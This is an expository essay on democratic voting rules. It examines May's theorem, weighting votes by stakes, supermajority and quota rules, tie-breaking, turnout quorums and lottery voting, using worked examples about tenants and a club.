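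Weighted votes break anonymity, because the boiler loses its lead if enough of its supporters swap ballots with people who have less at stake. But if two tenants swapped their stakes along with their ballots, the result would stay the same. The rule applies the same formula to everyone, and it looks unequal in May's framework partly because his ballots don't record stakes. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, classifies such a system as democratic but not politically equal, since everyone has some influence but not the same amount. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* goes further and argues that people with different voting weights can still relate to each other as equals if the weights reflect different stakes.

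### Who measures the stakes

Someone has to set the weights, and in a close vote that person may decide the result. In the tenants' case, the boiler wins only if each of its four supporters has more than 1.25 times the stake of each of the five roof supporters. The boiler supporters have an obvious reason to exaggerate how cold they are, and the others, who want the money spent on the roof, have an obvious motive to doubt them.

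Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer, so a vote still has something to settle. They want a theory of social justice to determine what counts as a stake, and they admit that their principle is a general guide, not a method ready for use. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also support weighting votes by how much a decision affects people, but they reject using a theory of justice to measure this. People disagree about justice, and democratic votes are partly meant to settle such disagreements. If a theory of justice sets the weights beforehand, voters never get to decide whether to accept it.

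That objection is strong, but another of theirs is weaker. They say this scheme would give two equally well-off people equal weight even if the decision affected one of them far more. The formula in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem doesn't have that consequence, because it sets each person's weight by the difference the decision makes to that person.

Angell and Huseby support their own version with a case of three people, A, B and C, and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who favours it, and hardly at all to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everyone loses on the question that matters most to them. All three pass if votes are weighted by how much each proposal matters to the voter. A group could get the same result without precise measurement by letting each person decide the question that matters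 most to her. For this reason, Brighouse and Fleurbaey see local government as a rough application of their principle.

Another worry is that the rich, with property and investments in many places, would collect more votes. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose instead that everyone receive the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Voters could then set their own priorities, and nobody would have to inspect their lives. Angell and Huseby concede that this looks easier to run, but object that it equalises voting power for its own sake. On their reading, a vote in France uses up more of a person's share than a vote in Sweden, because France has more power in the world. So if a French voter and a Swedish voter both had partners in Australia, the French voter would get less say in Australian decisions, even though those decisions mattered equally to both.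 As for the rich, Angell and Huseby reply that having money at stake is not the same as having an important interest, and that a poor community's way of life may outweigh a billionaire's investment. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

Most groups have good reason to keep equal votes even if weighting votes by stakes is right in principle, because stakes are hard to measure. The exceptions are when an undisputed record already fixes the stakes, as with shares in a company, or when the stakes differ so much that it makes sense to leave the decision to the people it affects. Low turnout can also give more influence to voters with more at stake, even when votes are equal. If 40 voters out of 100 have a great deal at stake and the other 60 have little, the 40 will win under simple majority rule if they all vote the same way and more than 20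 of the others stay at home.

### Whether experts should have more votes

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, although they accept unequal votes in principle. A heating engineer knows which boiler will last, but that doesn't give her a right to speak for the other tenants' interests or make her more inclined to promote them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should have more influence in the discussion, where they have to persuade people with reasons, but no more voting power than their stakes justify. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly proposes different principles of equality for deliberation and for decision.

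The argument changes if everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. Suppose a panel of three must judge whether a boiler is safe. One member is right 90 per cent of the time, the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three will be right about 79 per cent of the time, so the panel would do better to follow its best member. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed members may deserve more power in cases like this.

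A panel that breaks anonymity by giving some members' votes more weight should be able to show that its members share a goal and that it can reliably tell who is more accurate, for example from a record of past judgments. The tenants choosing between a roof and a boiler don't meet the first requirement because they want different things. Without a reliable way to judge accuracy, a panel has no basis for assigning weights, and equal votes are the natural choice.

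### Who is a voter

May's theorem takes a list of n voters as given and does not address how the list was drawn up. Its anonymity condition requires equal treatment only among the people on the list. Suppose three of the tenants each have a lodger, and the lodgers, who share the cold flats, would all vote for a boiler. If only tenants vote, the roof wins by five to four. If lodgers vote too, the boiler wins by seven to five. Both votes follow simple majority rule and meet all four conditions. A club that gives each member one vote can therefore meet May's conditions even if it excludes everyone else its decisions affect.

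One widely discussed answer is the *all-affected principle*, which Angell and Huseby define as the view that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. The principle would include the lodgers, and perhaps the neighbours who have to put up with the scaffolding. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every real election already uses unequal weights in one respect, because outsiders have a weight of zero. Their principle therefore also covers who should be included, giving some power to everyone with a stake and none to anyone else.

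They make exceptions for people who can't represent themselves. They favour a minimum voting age because age is a public standard that carries no stigma, but they would not grade people above that age by competence. They would not give parents extra votes, since parents have no special insight into their children's long-term political interests. They think it is usually wrong to take the vote away from prisoners, who still have a stake in the society they will return to.

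Political theorists dispute all of this. Wodak's argument is compatible with giving the vote to all adult citizens or to everyone a policy affects. The tenants also cannot settle the matter by a majority vote among themselves, because a vote by only the nine of them on whether to admit the lodgers already excludes the lodgers.

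## Whether every option should be treated the same

Suppose a club of 100 members changes its rules only if at least 60 vote for the change. A proposal gets 55 votes in favour and 45 against, so it fails. This voting rule is anonymous, because if any two members had exchanged ballots, the count would still have been 55 to 45. But it is not neutral, because a neutral rule would have reversed the result if all 100 members had switched sides. Here the proposal would have failed again, with only 45 votes in favour.

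The rule meets May's other two conditions. It returns exactly one result for every profile, and it is positively responsive because it is monotonic and never produces a tie. It breaks only neutrality, which concerns options. Anyone who thinks a supermajority rule treats voters unequally therefore has to show how a bias between options becomes a bias between people.

### The rules that remain without neutrality

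Suppose all 100 members vote and the rule must always pick a winner. By anonymity, the result depends only on how many vote for change. By monotonicity, if some number of votes is enough for change to win, any larger number is enough too. So unless change can never win, the rule has a *quota*, the smallest number of votes that is enough. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) contains the same argument for groups that combine networks instead of votes. There are 102 such rules, because the quota can be any whole number from 0, where change always wins, to 101, where it never does.

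Simple majority rule is not one of them, because it declares a tie at 50 votes each. If a rule allows ties, each option has its own quota, and the result is a tie if neither option reaches its quota. Perry and Powers (2010), in *Anonymity, monotonicity, and quota pair systems*, proved that, with two options and a fixed number of voters, a rule is anonymous and monotonic if and only if a system of paired quotas determines it. When all 100 members vote, some of the possible pairs are as follows.

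| Rule | Votes change needs | Votes the status quo needs | Result at 55 to 45 for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 51 | change |
| 60 votes for change | 60 | 41 | status quo |
| 60 votes for either option | 60 | 60 | tie |
| 40 votes for change | 40 | 61 | change |
| Unanimity for change | 100 | 1 | status quo |

Neutrality requires the two quotas to be equal. They can't both be 50 or less, because both options could then reach them at once. If they are both 52 or more, several neighbouring counts are ties, so one extra vote may not break a tie, but positive responsiveness requires that it does. That leaves a quota of 51 for each option, which is simple majority rule. Grossi shows that monotonicity alone would also allow higher equal quotas, such as those of the third rule in the table.

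A quota can also be lower than half. *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which hears a case if four of its nine justices vote to.

Goodin and List (2003) prove in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options alike and also avoid ties when one side has more votes. Suppose any 41 members of the club can block a change. If the rule treats the options alike, any 41 can also block the status quo. When 59 members want change and 41 don't, each side blocks the other, and the result is a tie even though one side leads by 18 votes. The club avoids such ties by favouring the status quo.

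How far the club departs from neutrality depends on its quota. With a quota of 60, if everyone switches sides, the result reverses as long as one side has at least 60 votes. It stays the same if support for change is from 41 to 59, which covers 19 of the 101 possible counts. With a quota of 75, it would stay the same in 49 counts. Hermida-Rivera proves that the supermajority rules with a given quota are the only rules that satisfy this partial neutrality, anonymity and a form of monotonicity. He defends partial neutrality by arguing that a narrow majority suggests the group is unsure, and that an unsure group should avoid a risky reform. This argument makes sense for a group judging a question of fact, but less sense for the tenants, who may be evenly divided between a roof and a boiler even though each is certain which they want.

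### Whether a bias between options is a bias between voters

The club would get the same results from a majority vote in which each ballot against change counted as 1.45 votes. Forty opponents would have 58 votes and lose to 60 supporters, while 41 opponents would have 59.45 and beat 59 supporters. Goodin and List quote a writer named Reimer, who complained in 1951 that such rules give more weight to the views of each member of the minority.

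In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg bases her objection on the reason for counting votes. Ancient assemblies often decided by acclamation, in which the crowd shouted and no individual's view was recorded. On her account, people began to count votes when they came to regard each voter's judgment as worth counting. She argues that equal respect in a democracy means presuming that all citizens' judgments have equal merit, and that a rule that weighs them unequally is an affront to their dignity. She concludes that majority rule should be the default.

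Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, reviewed Schwartzberg's book favourably in "The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests", published in The New Republic. He admits that a supermajority rule respects equality in a "bloodless" sense, because before a vote anyone might turn out to belong to the minority that gets its way. But he thinks people can usually tell in advance who will benefit, and often it is those who are already well off. He compares this kind of equality to the equal right of rich and poor to sleep under bridges. When a 55–45 vote falls short of the required supermajority, the 55 also know that they outnumber the 45 who defeated them. Schwartzberg calls the 45 an "enumerated minority". Vermeule thinks that repeated defeats of this kind can destroy goodwill among citizens, though he says nobody can prove it.

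Vermeule also cites May's theorem in support of majority rule. The legal scholar Michael Rappaport replies in *More on Supermajority Rules*, published in Law & Liberty, that each voter still has one vote under a supermajority rule. He says the rule privileges a decision, which means only that someone must justify the privilege. He and his co-author John McGinnis defend supermajorities for spending laws, for example, because they think special interests push such laws through too easily. He notes that outside politics, it is sensible for people who tend to overeat to put extra obstacles between themselves and food.

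Rappaport's position makes most sense if voters are not tied to particular options. A member who opposes today's change may favour tomorrow's, and the extra weight of 0.45 goes to whoever opposes the change, not to any particular member. On this view, a rule can be biased against an option without wronging anyone.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, influence and success. A member's vote can change the result only when exactly 59 of the other 99 support the change. If the others all toss coins, the chance of this is about 1.3 per cent whether she supports the change or opposes it, so supporters and opponents have equal influence. But their success is very unequal, because she gets the result she wants about 98 per cent of the time if she opposes the change and only about 3.5 per cent of the time if she supports it.

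Political equality, as defined here, concerns influence, so Rappaport has the stronger argument about a single vote. But equal influence alone is not enough, since a rule that ignores every ballot also provides it. The difference in success is also harder to dismiss if the same people lose every time.

### When the burden falls on one group

American courts have had to decide when a burden on an option becomes discrimination against people. In April 1968, the voters of Roane County, West Virginia, voted on whether to borrow $1.83 million for school buildings. The proposal won 51.55 per cent of the vote, but the state required 60 per cent, so it failed. Supporters sued, alleging that the schools had hardly improved since 1946 and that four similar proposals had failed despite winning between 52.51 and 55.84 per cent.

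The supporters lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Gordon v. Lance* (1971). The Court accepted that any departure from strict majority rule "gives disproportionate power to the minority", but found nothing in the Constitution that requires a majority to win on every issue. It asked whether the rule singled out an identifiable class of people. The 60 per cent requirement applied to all public borrowing, whether for schools, sewers or highways, and the Court could find no distinct group that favoured borrowing over other ways of raising money. It contrasted this with *Hunter v. Erickson*, an earlier case in which a rule singled out people who would benefit from laws against racial, religious or ancestral discrimination.

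The tenants could use the same test. If three of them live directly under the leaking roof, a rule that requires a supermajority only for roof repairs burdens those three, even though it names no one. A supermajority requirement for all spending above a certain sum does not single them out in the same way.

The test depends more on what a rule covers than on who keeps losing under it. Parents of schoolchildren were an identifiable group in each of the Roane County votes, even if they had no special interest in sewers. The Court also left open whether a rule could require unanimity or give a veto to a very small group.

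### Biases that many people accept

Goodin and List allow exceptions to neutrality as well as to anonymity, for example in some jury decisions and referendums. In their paper on supermajorities, they add that anyone defending a supermajority rule must justify the strength of its bias as well as the direction. A good reason to make change harder does not by itself justify requiring 60 votes instead of 55.

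Criminal trials are the easiest case for treating the options differently, because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Schwartzberg and Vermeule both make an exception for juries. We can estimate how large the majority should be if we assume jurors judge independently, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely before they vote. Each vote for guilt then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, and each vote for innocence divides them by 1.5.

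| Jurors for guilt, out of twelve | Chance that the defendant is guilty |
|---|---|
| 7 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |

If a conviction requires 95 per cent certainty, ten jurors must vote for it. English law also permits ten-to-two verdicts, but the match depends on the numbers chosen here. If each juror were right 80 per cent of the time, eight votes would be enough. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) studied groups whose members share a goal but may judge wrongly, and found that the best supermajority depends on the members' ability, the group's size and how strongly the group should favour the status quo from the start.

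English juries need ten votes to acquit as well as to convict, so the voting rule treats the verdicts alike. The bias toward the defendant comes from the burden of proof, and because a hung jury leaves the defendant unconvicted, though there may be another trial. Goodin and List note that both parties in a civil trial face the same standard of proof, because there is no reason to presume that either is right.

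An irreversible choice removes the chance to correct a mistake. If the tenants wrongly decide to keep their garden, they can sell it next year, but if they wrongly sell it, they may never get it back. People who can't vote yet may also have to live with the result. In *Gordon v. Lance*, the Court observed that voters who approve a bond commit the credit of "generations yet unborn", and thought some restriction on this reasonable. But leaving things alone can also be irreversible, as when the roof leaks for so long that the timbers rot. This argument supports a bias towards whichever option is easier to undo, which is not always the status quo.

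Constitutional amendments are more controversial. Schwartzberg lists three common reasons for making them hard to pass: people need stable rules in order to plan, important changes should have broad support, and a bare majority might abuse a vulnerable minority. Rappaport adds that constitutional provisions need to be better than ordinary laws because they are harder to repeal, and he thinks a supermajority requirement improves their quality.

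Schwartzberg replies that a vote threshold is too blunt an instrument for these purposes. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution failed in 1982 because only 35 of the necessary 38 states had ratified it, and she calculates that seven more votes across three state senates would have been enough. In an interview with CMC Forum, she says that supermajority rules have surely blocked some bad amendments as well. Supermajority rules protect a minority only if it benefits from the existing rules. Vermeule, citing the political scientist Anthony McGann, notes that they make it harder for a minority to change existing rules that oppress it. For example, the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators prevent a vote by refusing to end debate, helped opponents of civil rights legislation.

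The medieval Church adopted a supermajority rule for electing popes after it gave up hope that the electors would always agree. The rule made it easier to reach a decision than requiring unanimity would have. Schwartzberg thinks such rules are much less suited to their modern use, which is to restrain majorities.

She would prefer to slow majorities down, for instance by requiring two majority votes on an amendment, some time apart, before ratification. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that this brings back the bias in favour of the status quo. He is right that the procedure is not neutral. If 55 members support a change in March but only 45 do in November, it fails, and it would also fail if everyone had voted the other way both times. But if the same 55 support it on both occasions, it passes, whereas a 60-vote rule would block it however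 long they waited. So if the worry is haste, requiring two votes guards against it and does less harm to a settled majority than a 60-vote rule.

Posner also objects that almost all clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules, yet people join them voluntarily. This is some evidence that members don't find such rules insulting. It is weaker evidence about a state, which most people cannot easily leave.

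### Who decides what counts as the status quo

Suppose the club's contract with a cleaning company is about to expire, and 55 of the 100 members want to keep the company. If the motion is "renew the contract", it needs 60 votes and fails, so the company goes. If the motion is "replace the company", only 45 members support it, so the company stays. Whoever words the motion decides the outcome whenever the company has between 41 and 59 supporters. The ballots are still exchangeable, but the member who words the motion has far more influence than the others before anyone votes.

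The mathematics doesn't determine which option is the status quo either. Hermida-Rivera defines the "reform" as the option that needs the quota, so for each quota there are two rules, one for each way of assigning the labels. Goodin and List likewise say that the default is usually the existing arrangement but could be anything. Sometimes there is no single existing arrangement to choose. If the members of a federation have different policies, a common policy based on any one of them changes something for the rest.

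Even when everyone agrees what the status quo is, it may not have the support that its rivals need to pass. The political scientist Douglas Rae gave the example of a group that requires unanimity for everything and so can approve neither changing a policy nor keeping it. A group that wants to favour one side should therefore write the default into its rules before a dispute arises, and say what happens when a policy expires. Goodin and List report that the political philosopher Brian Barry thought a group with no grounds for favouring either side should use a simple majority.

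Someone also has to choose the quota. In British Columbia in 2005, the government required a new voting system to win 60 per cent of the provincial vote and a majority in 60 per cent of the districts. The proposal, which came from an assembly of citizens chosen almost at random, carried 77 of the 79 districts but won only 57.7 per cent of the vote.

If a quota also governs its own repeal, the minority it protects can keep it in place. For example, 55 members of the club could not replace the 60-vote rule with simple majority rule. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, describes a result by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, who compared rules ranging from simple majority to unanimity. They assumed that people prefer whichever rule will more often give them what they want. When each rule also decides on its own replacement, only simple majority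 rule is stable, meaning its users would never vote to replace it. Barberà and Jackson considered only anonymous rules, and Gafni shows that without this limit, under some assumptions, only dictatorship is stable.

West Virginia's rule did not protect itself in this way, because an amendment needed two-thirds of the legislature but only a simple majority of the voters. At the oral argument in *Gordon v. Lance*, a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had put the 60 per cent rule to a vote in 1966, and that a majority had voted to keep it. That makes it harder to say that a minority imposed the rule on everyone else. But the 1966 vote was statewide, and two years later the rule defeated a majority of voters in a single county.

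## Ties, lotteries and strength of preference

A rule that requires 60 votes for change never produces a tie, because the status quo wins whenever change gets fewer. Simple majority rule treats the options alike, so it leaves an evenly split vote undecided. That does little harm if the group can talk for another week and vote again. But if only four tenants turn up, they split two against two, and the grant for the work expires at midnight, they will lose the grant unless they have a way to break the tie.

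*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) describes the simplest case, in which two people want different things. If the votes alone must determine a single winner, the rule has to favour one of the people or one of the options. The tenants can give the chair a casting vote, which violates anonymity, or name a default, which violates neutrality. Doing nothing is also a default, and it favours whoever prefers the building as it is. The remaining possibility is to toss a coin. Brandt notes that most voting rules that seem to leave nothing to chance can produce ties, which are usually broken by drawing lots.

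A casting vote takes more influence from the other members in a small group than in a large one. Suppose the four tenants vote at random. If a coin breaks ties, each tenant's vote raises her side's chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points on average. If the chair breaks ties, her vote decides the result 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others decides it 25 per cent of the time. So the casting vote doubles the chair's influence and reduces everyone else's by a third. In a club of 100 it would still double the chair's influence, from about 8 per cent to 16, but the other members would lose only about a hundredth of theirs. A large club can reasonably accept that for convenience, but a committee of four has a much better reason to break ties with a coin.

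### Whether one vote should break every tie

Positive responsiveness, which lets one extra vote break any tie, is the most disputed of May's conditions. Critics usually find it too strong, according to Asan and Sanver's *Another characterization of the majority rule* (2002). Krukowski's *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates* (2023) quotes the economists Campbell and Kelly, who saw no clear reason to impose it.

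Llamazares (2005), in *The forgotten decision rules*, uses an example with 101 voters to show problems with simple majority rule. An option can win by one vote to none while 100 people abstain, and when the vote is 51 to 50, one voter who switches sides can reverse the result. Requiring an absolute majority prevents the win by one to none, but oddly, an option then wins by 51 to 50 and fails to win by 50 to none.

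Llamazares prefers rules that require a fixed margin. If an option must lead by more than 25 votes, it needs at least 26 supporters, and no group of fewer than 26 voters can turn a win for one side into a win for the other. One voter can still turn a win into a tie by reducing a lead of 26 to 25. Under any rule that allows both options to win, one ballot can sometimes change the result. A margin separates the two wins by a wide range of vote differences that count as ties, which helps only if the group can accept a tie.

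Other writers have tried to reach majority rule without assuming positive responsiveness. Fishburn's 1983 replacement instead limits how much one voter's change can affect the result. If one supporter of a winning option abstains, or one abstainer votes against it, the option may drop to a tie but not to defeat. This condition, anonymity and neutrality together don't single out majority rule, because a rule that declares every vote a tie meets all three.

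Asan and Sanver use two conditions instead. The first, Pareto optimality, here means that an option wins if somebody votes for it and nobody votes against it. The second, weak path independence, links the result in a large group to results in smaller ones. Quesada (2009), in *A short step between democracy and dictatorship*, groups weak path independence with a similar condition, *reducibility to subsocieties*, which Woeginger proposed in 2003.

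Woeginger had in mind a university council whose chair abstains while supervising a ballot. If the members take turns in the chair, there is one smaller council for each member who might be absent from the vote. His condition says that if each smaller council's result became a single ballot, a vote on those ballots would give the same result as the full council. In symbols, where P is the profile and P₋ᵢ is the same profile without voter i,

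f(P) = f(f(P₋₁), …, f(P₋ₙ)).

Suppose Ana and Dan want the roof and Ben wants the boiler. Under majority rule, the vote is tied if either Ana or Dan is left out, and the roof wins if Ben is left out. Treated as ballots, these three results are two abstentions and a vote for the roof, so the roof wins by Pareto optimality, as it does when all three people vote. Suppose instead that an option wins only if nobody opposes it, and every other vote is a tie. The full council is then tied because Ben opposes the roof. The smaller councils still produce two ties and a win for the roof, and when these results are treated as ballots, the roof wins because none of them opposes it. This differs from the full council's result, so the rule fails the condition.

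The same step works for any number of voters. If the roof leads, removing one voter leaves it ahead or level, so the new ballots contain votes for the roof and perhaps abstentions, and the roof wins. If the sides are level, removing a roof supporter puts the boiler ahead and removing a boiler supporter puts the roof ahead, so the new ballots are also level, and anonymity and neutrality require a tie.

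None of this allows a different rule. Majority rule is positively responsive, so any list of conditions that only majority rule meets must imply positive responsiveness, even if the list doesn't include it. The other conditions only change the reason for accepting it. Someone who saw no point in letting one vote break a tie may accept Woeginger's condition, but it gives no new reason to someone who thinks one vote out of 101 is too little support, because Pareto optimality already makes the lone voter win. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* instead requires, among other things, that no voter or group can gain by misreporting what they want.

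Quesada's own result suggests that avoiding ties is a large part of what distinguishes majority rule. He lists seven conditions that only majority rule meets, and shows that denying one of them produces a hierarchy of dictators, in which the highest-ranked person present always decides. That condition is, roughly, that in groups of three or more, a tie must be rarer than a win for a given option. Three voters who may abstain can produce 27 profiles. Under majority rule, each option wins in 10 of these and 7 are ties, while under a dictator who may abstain, each of the three results occurs in 9.

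### Turnout quorums

Many groups deal with thin support by requiring a minimum turnout. Suppose a club of 100 adopts a proposal if at least 50 members take part and more vote for it than against it. If 49 vote yes and nobody votes no, the proposal fails for lack of a quorum. If one more member then votes no, her no vote brings turnout to 50 and the proposal passes by 49 to 1.

This fault is worse than a tie that won't break, because the rule violates even monotonicity. "No" was winning, gained a vote, and lost. Like the tenants' quorum, the rule also rewards opponents for staying at home, since 30 of them would lose by 49 to 30 if they voted but win if they all abstained. The quorum was supposed to show that enough people cared, but it counts determined opponents who stay at home as people who don't care. It can also undermine ballot secrecy, because once opponents boycott a vote, anyone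 who goes to the polls is probably voting yes.

A group can guard against thin support in other ways. The table applies five rules to a club of 100, with votes for and against written as 49–1, for example. The last rule belongs to a family called semi-strict majorities, which Llamazares includes in his comparison.

| To pass, a proposal needs | 1–0 | 49–0 | 49–1 | 51–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More votes for than against | passes | passes | passes | passes |
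| The same, and a turnout of 50 | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| An absolute majority, 51 votes | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| A lead of more than 25 | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| More than 25 votes plus half the votes against | fails | passes | passes | passes |

Only the turnout quorum lets a vote against a proposal help it pass. The last rule does what people usually want from a quorum, which is to stop a handful of members from committing the whole club when few people vote. At full turnout it is the same as simple majority rule. Llamazares objects that one member switching sides can still change a close result under it, but this is also true of simple majority rule. A version that is easier to explain to members requires more votes for than against and at least 26 votes in favour.

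### Letting one ballot decide

May considered only rules under which the votes alone determine the outcome, and he gave no argument for excluding chance. Saunders uses this gap to introduce *lottery voting*, in which everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides. He takes the name from Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing representatives. Amar favored it partly because it would protect minorities of every kind, including libertarians and socialists, with less need for judges to decide which ones deserve special help.

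In lottery voting the votes set the odds, unlike in a coin toss between the options. If r people vote for the roof and b for the boiler, the roof wins with probability r/(r + b). In a club of 100 that splits 60 to 40, the larger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each voter is equally likely to hold the deciding ballot, but voters on the larger side are more likely to get what they want.

Strictly speaking, lottery voting breaks May's conditions, since one profile can lead to different outcomes. But each condition has a natural counterpart for probabilities. The rule always picks an option, provided that somebody votes. If two voters exchange ballots, r and b stay the same, and so do the odds, which gives a form of anonymity. If everyone switches sides, the options swap odds, which gives a form of neutrality. An extra vote for an option always raises its chance of winning, unless that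 chance is already 100 per cent. In an early version of the argument, Saunders (2005) claimed only "non-negative responsiveness", which suggests that extra votes do no harm, but lottery voting meets the stronger condition. At 60 to 40, for example, one more vote changes nothing under majority rule but changes the odds under lottery voting.

May's own condition is stronger because it requires that a vote that breaks a tie make victory certain. Under lottery voting, a member who switches sides when the vote is 50 to 50 raises her new side's chance of winning only to 51 per cent. Anyone who rejects lottery voting for this reason needs to justify why a tiny lead should guarantee victory.

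Once chance is allowed, more than one rule meets the looser versions of May's conditions. Lottery voting meets them, and so does a rule that tosses a coin to choose between majority rule and lottery voting, which would give a side with 60 of 100 votes an 80 per cent chance of winning. Majority rule with a coin toss for ties meets them only if responsiveness just requires that an extra vote never lowers an option's chance.

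*Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) adds enough conditions to single out lottery voting. It covers rules for any number of options. It requires the probabilistic forms of anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, and that an option never win if everyone prefers some other option to it. Finally, a group that uses the rule to choose among voting rules should end up with the same rule. Barberà and Jackson found that simple majority rule passes a test of this kind, but none of the rules they compared used chance. Hermida-Rivera's test is also fairly lenient. When voters are indifferent between rules because they would pick the same option, a rule has to pass the test for only one way of ordering those rules, since no rule could pass for every way.

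### Permanent minorities

Saunders's main reason for taking lottery voting seriously is that some people lose every time under majority rule. He imagines nine voters, five of whom always vote together. The other four may sometimes want what the five want, but their votes never affect the result. If the five tenants who want a roof also agree about the garden, the stairs and the rent for the laundry room, the other four could stop attending meetings without changing any decision.

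Majority rule is easiest to defend when people divide differently on different questions, so that those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Members of a permanent minority, however, know before they vote that they will lose. Saunders compares asking them to accept majority rule to asking someone to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin.

Suppose the club of 100 splits 60 to 40 in the same way on ten decisions in a row.

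| | Majority rule | Lottery voting |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the 40 win | 0 | 4 on average |
| Chance that the 40 win nothing | 100% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the 40 win more than half | 0% | 17% |
| Members who get their way on each decision | 60 | 52 on average |

Lottery voting spreads success more evenly than majority rule but produces less of it in total. Brandt compares the two rules for three people who split two to one. Their average chance of satisfaction is 2/3 under majority rule and 5/9 under the lottery, and he adds that the gap widens if they dislike risk. Saunders accepts that majority rule satisfies more people on each occasion, but he argues that the lottery distributes wins better. If five people disagree with three on eight decisions, majority rule gives each of the five eight wins and each of the three none. Under the lottery, each of the five wins five times and each of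 the three wins three times, which he considers a better distribution even though the total falls from 40 to 34.

He supports proportional chances with the example of a society in which three-quarters of the people always want to save money and a quarter would rather pay for clean streets and trees. If they face four such choices, it seems unfair for the savers to win all four. Tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Giving each group a chance proportional to its size would give the smaller group one win on average.

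Philosophers have debated a similar question about whom to save when a rescuer can reach either one person or five. John Taurek proposed tossing a coin, so that each person has an equal chance. T. M. Scanlon replied that a coin toss gives the extra people no weight, and that we should save the five. Others favour a lottery that gives the larger group a better chance, which Saunders thinks is easier to accept in politics than in a rescue. In a vote, often neither outcome is worse from an impartial point of view, and voters want both to win and to have their views count.

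A majority could also choose to give way occasionally, but Saunders points out that this is hard to organise. Even if all 60 members of the majority agree that the minority of 40 should sometimes win, at least 11 of them must vote against their own wishes in the same vote, and they have no procedure for deciding which 11 or when.

He recommends lottery voting only where a lasting minority would otherwise have no say, the dispute is about interests or values rather than facts, and no option on the ballot is terrible. It suits groups with a lot of trust and not much to lose, such as friends choosing a restaurant. Where majorities shift, he thinks majority rule may well be better because it satisfies more people. Majority rule can also be more accurate on questions of fact. If nine voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and judge independently, a majority is right about 73 per cent of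 the time, while a ballot drawn at random is right only 60 per cent of the time.

### Objections to lottery voting

The most obvious fear is that a dangerous minority might win. Saunders replies that a racist policy is wrong because it is unjust, and it would be no less unjust if a majority voted for it. Courts could strike down such policies under either rule, and a group could also exclude options that get less than 10 per cent of the vote. He suspects that many votes for extremists are protests by people who are sure the extremists will lose, and that some of these voters would be more careful if any ballot might decide the outcome.

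A threshold does not help with medium-sized groups that make extreme demands. A party has to compromise to win enough support under majority rule, but under lottery voting it may prefer a 30 per cent chance of everything it wants to a deal that gives it half. Saunders admits that this would be a serious problem. He suggests public voting, so that people have to defend selfish demands openly and can trust each other to keep bargains, but public voting also exposes people to pressure. In the end he relies on voters to be reasonable, which is least likely in a bitterly divided group.

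Another objection is that lottery voting gives a minority only a chance of winning. An unlucky minority could lose all ten votes, whereas a rota would guarantee it four wins. Saunders thinks a rota would be impractical because groups change and because each side would try to bring important questions forward when its turn came. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker than it looks, since he recommends lottery voting only where the groups are fairly fixed, which is where a rota is easiest to run.

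Some critics worry that lottery voting wastes discussion. If a debate moves opinion from an even split to 75–25, the side that won the argument still has a one in four chance of losing. Saunders answers with a debate that moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40. The minority made the better case but gains nothing from it under majority rule. Lottery voting always gives both sides a reason to persuade one more person, while a secure majority under majority rule can ignore everyone else.

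Different factions may also win on related questions and leave the group with incompatible policies. Majority rule has this problem too. One majority may vote for lower taxes, another for more spending on schools and a third for more on defence, even though the budget allows only two of the three. Saunders proposes putting decisions that depend on each other into a single vote, or announcing the first result before people vote on the next question.

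Repeated votes are harder to deal with. A 40 per cent minority that can bring its proposal back twice has a 78 per cent chance of winning at least one of the three draws. Saunders would protect each decision from being reopened for a period that members set in a separate vote held at the same time. Members would not yet know who had won, so they would have to weigh keeping a victory against being stuck with a defeat. Without a rule like this, whoever controls the agenda would have far more power than any ballot gives.

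Brandt notes that a majority defeated under lottery voting, as under a supermajority rule, knows that it outnumbers the winners and may resist. No design removes this difficulty. A permanent majority also has to agree to lottery voting beforehand, and it has the most to lose from the change, so the groups that most need lottery voting may be the least likely to adopt it.

### Ballots that record only a direction

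Under lottery voting, a minority's chance of winning depends only on its size. Neither lottery voting nor majority rule takes account of how much voters care. Suppose the club votes on whether to play music in its reading room. Fifty-five members would quite like it, and would each pay £2 a month for it. The other 45 can't read with music on, and would each pay £20 a month to keep the room quiet. The music wins by 55 to 45, although it is worth only £110 a month to its supporters and quiet is worth £900 a month to its opponents.

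Everyone would be better off if the 45 each paid £8 into a fund for the other 55 in return for a quiet room. Each of the 55 would get about £6.50, more than the music is worth to them, and the 45 would pay less than half of what the quiet room is worth to them. Majority rule can therefore pick an outcome that every member would trade for another. This doesn't mean that clubs should sell decisions, since £20 means less to a rich member than to a poor one.

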